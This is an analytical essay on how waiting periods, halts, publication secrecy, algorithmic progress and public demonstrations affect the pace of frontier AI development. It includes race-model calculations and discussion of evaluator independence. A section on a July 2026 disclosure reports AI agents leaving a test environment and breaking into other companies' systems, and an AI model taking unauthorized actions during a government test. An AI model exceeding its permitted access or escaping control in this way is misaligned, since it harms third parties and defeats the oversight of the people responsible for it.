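| Legal wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
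| Legal wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

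The pretraining delay has little effect in the model because research continues in the meantime, so the company has six more weeks of improvements to use when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay, but he still expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up.

Lifland generously assumed that the legal waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities." A company might avoid it by making many upgrades, each too small to count. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He also favors a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would limit experiments directly.

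Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and waits 14 days each time, it gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the legal wait. These figures are closer to upper limits, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits, when in reality researchers would keep working with the previous model.

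### The case for a general halt

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver has to stop, since nobody knows where the edge is. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't, because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness."

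Soares's reasoning about serial research also makes these measures look far too small. In his toy model, four alignment problems take 25 years each, and 84 days would be about 1% of the time needed for one of them.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow this without an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

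MIRI's researchers argue for a halt enforced by treaty, which they think might have to last for decades. Their draft agreement, which MIRI would introduce in stages, relies on countries finding and monitoring existing AI chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. This approach targets the feedback loop of automated AI research more directly than a ban on releases would, since experiments and AI researchers both run on chips. MIRI also wants to restrict some research, because monitoring would work less well if algorithms improved until a small, hidden group of chips was enough to train a frontier model.

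Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position seems to conflict with the conditional support for a pause that Anthropic expressed in June, although he could think such a pause desirable in principle and still expect its conditions never to be met.

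Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. If present methods would almost certainly lead to extinction, it makes little difference who uses them first, so a company loses little by stopping. If careful developers can make the risk small, a company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. Amodei knows a great deal about current models from working inside a frontier company, but the question depends on much more capable models, which nobody has experience with.

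### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his September essay, and Karpf thinks each of his proposals would benefit the company. He also expects Anthropic to revise them if they hinder it.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but the government requires bank supervision and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal.

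The later METR study at Anthropic supports part of his argument. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to it for eleven weeks, a small team for such a large company. Anthropic could redact anything it had not already made public. But METR still published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

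Amodei's November proposals answer some of Karpf's criticism. The law he proposes would require every frontier company to admit evaluators, and it would allow the government to overrule a company's decision to train or use a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides how long its own waiting period lasts.

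### What restraint would still achieve

If automated research drives most progress, withholding a paper delays the frontier by less. A method that saves a month of work at the old pace saves about two weeks when research moves twice as fast. Rivals may also rediscover secret methods sooner. In Cotra's simple model, discovery speeds up by the square root of the increase in labor, so ten times as much labor makes it about 3.2 times as fast. A rival that would once have needed a year to rediscover a method would then need less than four months.

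That doesn't make the harm proportionally smaller. If dangerous capabilities were 24 months away at the old pace, they are 12 months away at double the pace, and two weeks is the same share of the remaining time as a month was before. Each remaining month is also more valuable for safety work that AI can't speed up. In the earlier formula, m falls but h may rise.

Rediscovery is also slower for companies without strong internal models, so a published method could help them more than it helps the leader. Anthropic evidently believes that information still matters, since it told METR that the redacted material could accelerate other developers. A company that fears being overtaken will not slow down for long, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. Keeping methods private could protect the lead that lets a company slow down, although the company might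 use that lead to go faster instead.

Open weights create a different problem for a waiting period, because once a developer publishes a model that is good at AI research, anyone with enough chips can use it immediately, including companies outside the country that imposed the wait. As AI becomes able to do more research, releasing weights provides more research labor to anyone who can run them. A rule on automated research would therefore have to cover the release of such models or restrict the chips that run them.

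## How much publication speeds up other developers

Publishing a breakthrough shortens timelines only if other developers would not soon have found it themselves. They also have to read the paper and act on it, and the method has to help at the scale they can afford.

Publishing a method shortens timelines most when dangerous capabilities would arrive before another developer discovered the same method. A better method usually gives a one-time gain, because the same chips produce a more capable model from then on. Suppose a paper provides a gain equal to ten months of growth in computing power, and a rival would have published the same idea two years later. For those two years, developers are up to ten months ahead of where they would have been. After that, they would have had the method anyway, so the lead disappears. If dangerous capabilities arrive later still, the paper has brought them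 forward only through side effects, such as earlier follow-up research or increased investment.

### The transformer

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Older networks such as the LSTM read text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words at once, so developers can split its training across many chips. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was a transformer, in June 2018, and Google released BERT that October.

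Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that the transformer needed about a seventh of the compute that older designs did for the same performance. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a third to less than a fortieth. They equate the gain to nearly two years of the field's algorithmic progress.

Those two years measure the idea's value. How much its publication sped up other developers also depends on when someone else would have had the idea, which nobody knows. Researchers had used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in older types of network since 2014, so the main part of the design was already public. If another group had found the rest by 2020, today's developers would have the same design and chips, but they would have had less time to build on the design, and the investment that followed GPT-3 and ChatGPT might have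 come later.

### The Chinchilla result

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas for how a language model improves with size, data and compute. The formulas implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and only a little on more data. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but they trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and performed better. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and about as much training text as Chinchilla.

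No one publicly corrected the original mistake for 26 months, although any large lab could have rechecked the formulas. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later researchers traced it to small test models, uncounted parameters and a fixed setting for the start of training. Of the three cases here, this is the best evidence that developers can learn something from a paper that they would otherwise have missed for years. But a lab could have found the mistake and kept quiet. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and has never disclosed how it balanced model size and training data.

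Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, that saving equals roughly 5 to 10 months of growth. Small developers gained much less, because the old and new recipes are nearly the same at small scales and diverge as compute increases.

Chinchilla's exact recipe has since become much less important. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that frontier developers now exceed its recommended ratio of data to model size by up to 100 times, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

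### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that its performance improved with more training and more time to reason. OpenAI withheld the algorithm and showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1's preview. The finished version, R1, came out on January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1's preview. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper about the method.

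In outline, the method has the model write several answers to a problem whose solution a computer can check, such as a mathematics question. The computer scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. Over many problems, the model learns to reason at length and check its own work. DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't need OpenAI's help with the technique, though it may have needed o1 as evidence that using the technique on a large scale was worth the money.

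| Result | Made public | A prominent use or match elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, published | June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Chinchilla, published | March 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| o1, method withheld | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet it spread fastest. Developers had far more money and staff by 2024 than in 2017, when the transformer paper was published. They could also already see from o1 that the method worked, while readers of the transformer paper had to judge for themselves whether its approach did.

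Other developers were close behind too. Alibaba and Google released previews of reasoning models in November and December 2024, and Moonshot AI announced one on the same day as R1. DeepSeek's paper probably saved little time for companies like these. It was more useful to universities and small companies, which could now copy a method that worked.

Four months is a poor estimate of how long secrets last in general. Journalists reported on OpenAI's internal reasoning research in November 2023, and counting from then, the secret lasted 14 months, until R1. A rival caught up quickly only after OpenAI put a product on sale. The case is also easy to study because a rival caught up, whereas outsiders may not know about a method that nobody has matched.

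### What studies of algorithmic progress measure

Researchers have also tried to measure algorithmic progress as a whole. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection that researchers have long used for such tests. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D. They then let better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

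L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, a and b are the rates of progress, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which makes models about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Growth in compute still accounted for most of the improvement in performance (60% to 95%).

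The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, later called this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He noted a critic's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The study also can't reliably measure how much any one innovation contributed over a short period, so it can't be used to estimate the contribution of most individual papers.

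*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead used experiments that trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

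The transformer itself was different because its advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was far below that of the largest models, and got a 352-fold gain. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Chinchilla and by 2.6 for all the smaller changes together gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The figure of 88% for the two big changes comes from this calculation.

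That result rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM tests used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the 2023 estimate. The researchers also left out improvements in data. If they are right, two papers did more to speed up AI than all the other innovations they counted combined. Withholding one rare idea could then slow other developers a great deal, even though withholding routine improvements would have little effect.

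A method whose value depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so its inventors might publish it without realizing its value, and readers might ignore it. Small developers may be right to ignore it, because at the smallest scales in the study, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than computer hardware did. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to use it.

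### Data, and what companies keep to themselves

Patel and Han tested how much a developer could gain from published work alone. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. With the newest recipe and data combined, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 per year.

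This suggests that publishing a good dataset can help others more than publishing a new design. But small models are especially sensitive to poor data, so the benefit may be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they let developers train on huge numbers of chips without the process breaking down, which their small experiments could not show.

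Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate knowledge that developers share from knowledge they keep private. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their regression splits each score into the effects of training compute, release date, developer and the individual model. They treat improvement across all developers over time as shared progress, and a lasting advantage at one company as its "secret sauce."

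Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Methods mattered much more among smaller models, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Shared and private techniques contributed about equally to that drop.

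The 7.5-fold figure is closer to an upper limit on publication's effect than an estimate of it, because developers also come to share a method when several of them discover it, when staff change jobs or when one company trains on another's outputs. But the study provides little evidence about the biggest papers, because the transformer and Chinchilla were both public before the earliest model in the study came out. Private techniques may also be hard to pass on. Even within one company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others, and part of that difference may come from experimentation and tuning that a paper would not capture.

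Estimates of the yearly rate vary widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Published recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Changes in design and training, extrapolated to typical notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
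| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including data | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, so it measures how fast compute requirements fall for developers who are catching up. These developers can use distillation and other people's data, neither of which moves the frontier, so the estimate is more relevant to how fast abilities spread than to how fast the frontier advances. A drop that fast would also undermine the chip monitoring that MIRI wants. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

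*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may now keep their best methods secret, which would make it harder for small developers to catch up. In its model, small developers still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some progress.

### What companies still publish

OpenAI left the model's size, design, training data and training compute out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. By early 2024, leading companies were telling employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described a study that found the industry was withholding key information.

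Google DeepMind has restricted publication despite its history of open research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer work today, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

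DeepSeek matched o1 in less than six months. If rivals can usually find an idea that quickly, the strongest of them learn little from a paper published after a six-month delay, so publishing it causes almost no speed-up. For an idea like Chinchilla, which others overlooked for two years, the same delay removes only part of the speed-up.

A July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford, and his team measures how much AI startups publish. It covers all 317 AI "unicorns," private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025, and counts papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. The blog Roughly Daily quotes the results from Celina Zhao's report for *Science*. More than half of the companies had no such publication, and together the unicorns accounted for one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI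 received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

These numbers are weaker evidence about capability breakthroughs than they seem. The study leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, which have published much of the field's best-known work. It also leaves out released code and weights, as well as blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now describe their models. And a startup that builds a product on someone else's model may have no breakthrough to publish. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't check many companies' claims than that useful methods have stopped spreading.

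AI companies have a fairly clear economic reason not to publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents, while AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anybody pays Google to use them.

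Chinese companies in the study consistently published more than American ones, so when an American lab withholds a method, a Chinese competitor may work it out and publish it, as DeepSeek did with R1. This limits how much the leading labs can slow the field by withholding methods, unless their competitors do the same.

### How ideas spread without papers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the research firm Zeki in Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026). Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. If so, the rules kept some papers from competitors but also led some of the people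 who could have written them to join those competitors. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since competitors were also offering a great deal of money.

Developers can learn from rumors that something is possible, as happened before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They can also copy the ability itself through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's full reasoning, which would have been valuable training material. It later said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, so DeepSeek's R1 may not have been a purely independent discovery.

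Thieves can obtain information that no company would publish. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. Outsiders can't tell how common such thefts are, because successful ones may never become public.

Anyone can read a paper, but developers who are already strong can more easily hire a DeepMind researcher or pay for millions of answers from a rival's model. Withholding papers therefore does more to keep methods from small developers than from the few companies most likely to build dangerous AI first, so it may reduce the harm from methods spreading more than the harm from faster progress.

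### What secrecy costs outside oversight

The same documents often contain both a company's methods and evidence about risk, so a company that protects its methods may also hide the evidence. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

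OpenAI and Anthropic had both said in September that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies still wanted strict control as of October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

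The fear of leaks is reasonable, because staff take a lot of knowledge with them when they move. But barring evaluators from working at two labs would also make it harder for them to compare the labs' safety practices. And a company with the right to approve a report has power over its conclusions as well as over secrets, even if the company never uses that power.

Secrecy under DeepMind's rules can extend beyond methods. Researchers said the lab had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than competitors' and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing either kind of paper would not necessarily help other developers train better models.

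Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that in November 2026 DeepMind employees were also objecting to contracts that limit what they can say publicly about the company. The disputed clauses restrict criticism for life. Google said it doesn't enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). The researchers want it to change the old contracts as well. A promise not to enforce a clause gives a former employee much less protection than removing it. People who helped build these models are among the few who could warn the public about them.

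## Whether public demonstrations bring investment or caution

A company can help its rivals by showing that a method works, even if it keeps the method secret. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would return $500 million if it succeeded. A rival that gives the project a 10% chance of success expects a return of $50 million, so it has no reason to start. If a competitor then shows a working system, the rival might raise its estimate to 80%, which makes the expected return $400 million.

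A demonstration can also show rivals which approach to try. If ten approaches seem equally promising and each takes a month to test, a rival testing them one at a time will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. A product that reveals the right approach, as o1 did by visibly reasoning for a long time before answering, saves the rival four and a half of those months.

A single public demonstration can bring both investment and caution. Investors and job seekers who see it may move into AI, while voters and officials learn what the systems can do and may want limits on them.

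### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022. The launch showed how many people wanted to talk to a language model. It revealed little about methods, because developers could already pay to use closely related models.

ChatGPT's clearest effect was to make companies that already had chatbot technology much more willing to release it. Google had announced its own, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had kept it from most of the public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. When an advertisement for Bard was found to contain a factual error, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

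Investors also responded. On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion that year, about eight times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index. But total private investment in AI fell from about $103 billion to $96 billion, so some of the money may have moved from other kinds of AI.

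Much of this was already under way. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and journalists reported talks about further funding in October 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Training compute for the largest models grew about as fast before ChatGPT as after it. Each further increase costs more, though, and companies might not have kept up that pace without the customers and investors that ChatGPT attracted. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses, which ranged from one week to sixteen, are consistent with the launch mainly bringing forward spending that was already likely.

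Anthropic's experience suggests that one company could have gained little by waiting. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT a few months later started one anyway.

The new models also prompted warnings. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. No leading lab announced a pause, so the demonstrations of 2023 changed companies' products much faster than their care in training models.

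### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and method when it released the model on January 20, 2025, so R1 was more than a demonstration. But most investors were reacting to the news that a Chinese company with limited access to chips had apparently matched o1 at low cost. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company.

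DeepSeek's December paper on an earlier model, V3, put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The figure alarmed investors a month later, after a popular app drew their attention to it.

American companies responded by competing harder. Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases." In early February, Alphabet planned about $75 billion of capital spending for the year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 totals. Nvidia's shares were at a record high again by late June. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices on January 31, and members of Congress soon proposed a similar federal ban. These measures were about China and data security, and did nothing to slow AI development in the United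 States.

R1's effect is easy to overstate because several major AI announcements around its release were already planned. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, one day after R1 came out, but journalists had been reporting on the project since March 2024. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data center spending on January 3, and the Biden administration had issued its broadest controls on chip exports a week before R1. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini on January 31, about when it had promised to in December. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with an existing trend of falling prices. Altman's promise of earlier releases is the most direct evidence that R1 sped anything up.

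### The disclosure of July 21, 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The break-ins also showed the public what AI could do, but OpenAI had not planned them, and they revealed a failure of control.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then allowed the work to resume case by case. New monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

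Some people suspected that OpenAI was using the Hugging Face incident to advertise its models. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that a company would not invent an incident that made it stop training, but this argument would fail if OpenAI had needed to interrupt the training anyway.

OpenAI had other reasons for the new safeguards besides the break-in. On August 7 it concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. The company also described its measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). And because OpenAI knew about the break-in, it could have paused without telling anyone. The effects of the disclosure are easier to see in what other people did.

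Altman's public position changed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI development, but he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." He also told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. By late November he was promoting his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. But in early September, two weeks after describing its pause, OpenAI began its huge Navier–Stokes run, which may have met the new security rules but was hardly a general slowdown.

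*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

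Supporters of open models drew a different lesson. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no company would solve AI safety by "working in secret," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Less than a week after the disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the group formed out of frustration that Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models in its response and had to use Chinese ones. *Highlights* disputes the story that an open model defended Hugging Face, because the model analyzed records of the attack after it was over and didn't identify the culprit.

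Investors and customers do not seem to have been put off AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, cites a report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. Kahn also reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for public hostility to AI, while Amodei blamed a lack of trust and the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised. If Baker is right, warnings can reduce public support for AI while business customers keep buying more of it.

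### What was already in preparation

Caution had been growing before July. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the announcement pushed the Trump administration into deciding which models companies could release. Before OpenAI's disclosure, officials had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

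Nolan reported that the incidents prompted the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which AI company employees published a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its organizers had probably started before the disclosure. Anthropic's conditional support for a pause dates from June 4, and the statement, reprinted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, never mentions the break-in. Two advocacy groups helped to organize it, OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and more than 1,100 people at competing companies had signed by the first day. A week would have been very little time for all of that. But none of these accounts gives the date of a first draft, so the earlier start is not proven.

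The incident may still have persuaded people to sign. One OpenAI signatory wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than expected. But according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of employees signed at Anthropic and 3% at OpenAI. If the break-in had been the main motive, one might expect a higher share at OpenAI, though organizers may have reached more people at Anthropic.

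The dates are clearer for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that its sponsors had written before the incident became public. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23 and cited the incident as an example of why it was needed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

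### When a warning encourages a rival

A company that warns about a dangerous ability also tells competitors that it may be ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two labs. One lab has found verifiable evidence of a danger and can publish it or stay silent. Publishing lets defenders reduce the danger. The rival then decides whether to speed up its research. Speeding up is worthwhile only if the first lab is probably far ahead but still close enough to catch.

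As an invented example, suppose 60% of labs that find the danger are far ahead. The rival gains from speeding up if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the lab giving the warning is far ahead. A warning is worth 3.5 units to the lab that gives it, before reporting costs. If the rival speeds up, a lab that is far ahead loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. Reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units.

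If the rival always sped up after a warning, so few advanced labs would publish that speeding up would no longer pay. If it never did, more advanced labs would publish and it would pay again. The rival therefore speeds up with a probability p that leaves it indifferent:

0.6 × (3.5 − 3p) = 0.4 × (3.5 − p), so p = 0.5

The left side is proportional to the number of warnings from advanced labs, and the right side to the number from the others. At this balance, 20% of advanced labs and 30% of the others publish their evidence.

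If a government subsidy makes a warning worth 4.2 units, the shares rise to 24% and 36%, and the rival speeds up after 60% of warnings instead of 50%. Advanced labs still send exactly half the warnings, so someone who studied only the published warnings could miss that the race had intensified.

Ding also finds a reason for optimism. If a lab gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, including itself, then the warnings it chooses to give reduce the total risk, even though they encourage rivals. This may not hold if the lab also gains in other ways, such as through publicity. Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing." If a warning also wins customers or investors, a company might publish it even when encouraging rivals does more harm than the warning prevents.

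In the model, a warning reveals only the danger. Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning about Mythos, so competitors could learn about its progress directly. OpenAI soon expanded a program that gave selected security workers access to its models, but the program had existed since February. Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

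### When knowing a rival's abilities lowers risk

Economists and political scientists have also studied what happens when rivals can see each other's abilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability c, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = c − s. The first state wins with probability

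P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(k₁ − k₂)))

The number d measures how much a lead, rather than luck, decides the race. A state that is behind can easily win if d is small, but its chances fall almost to zero as d grows, even if it is only slightly behind. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. Each state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the states are.

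Suppose two equally capable states begin at full safety, and losing is as bad as a disaster. Each has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one of them cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its payoff becomes 0.9 × P:

| Decisiveness (d) | Chance of winning after the cut | Expected payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.89 |

At d = 1, cutting safety isn't worth it, even for a state that knows the race is level. At d = 50, both states are very tempted, and learning that they are equal can make both cut safety to get ahead.

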